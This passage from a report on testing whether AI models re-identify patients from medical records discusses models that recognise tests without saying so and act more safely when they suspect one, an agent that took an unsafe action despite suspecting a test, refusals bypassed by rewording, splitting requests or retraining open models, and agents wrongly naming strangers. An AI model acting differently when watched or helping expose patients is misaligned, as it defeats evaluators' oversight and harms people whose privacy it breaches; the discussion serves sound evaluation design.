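Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude. When testers asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without being asked only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Testers who relied on unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

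Some evidence links models' suspicion that they are being tested to safer behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% when it did not. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because a task that looks staged may also be more obviously dangerous. In one case, the model suspected a test and still took the unsafe action. But if suspecting a test does make models more careful, a re-identification test would underestimate how many patients they identify in real use.

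Testers can reduce this problem by copying the layout, abbreviations and errors of real hospital records. A developer could also check how often its models identify people in real conversations, though that would mean searching users' private messages for health information.

The test would also cover only the attempts its designers thought of. Lermen and colleagues found that small changes in wording got around the refusals they met. Testers can include reworded requests and requests split into harmless-looking parts, but a single request that looks like ordinary work may give the model no reason to refuse. To catch this kind of misuse, the developer would have to monitor a user's activity across many requests.

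Refusals offer much less protection when anyone can download the model. A user can retrain it to stop refusing or delete a privacy instruction, and no company monitors how they then use it. Testing such a model with its refusals removed best shows what an intruder could do. A good refusal score for a commercial model doesn't show how well patients are protected from someone who uses a different model.

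Running the test also carries risks. When an agent searches for a volunteer, it may send details from the medical record to a search company and collect information about the volunteer's relatives. It may also link the record to a stranger who never agreed to take part. In Wen and Li's experiment, when the right name appeared in the search results but the agent answered incorrectly, it named another specific person 82% of the time. Testers would have to keep all names and search logs confidential and let volunteers withdraw.

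Keeping the test records secret protects the volunteers and prevents developers from training models on the answers. Wen and Li have not released their interviews or the interviewees' names, and are designing a service that would let other researchers run tests without seeing the data. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* forbids training the models under evaluation on its test sessions.

Secrecy also makes a test harder to trust, because outsiders can't check whether the records are realistic or whether the requests labeled legitimate really are. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the fictional patients and keep the volunteers' records private. If a model refused far more reliably with the published patients than with unpublished fictional ones of the same kind, its developer might have trained it on the test.
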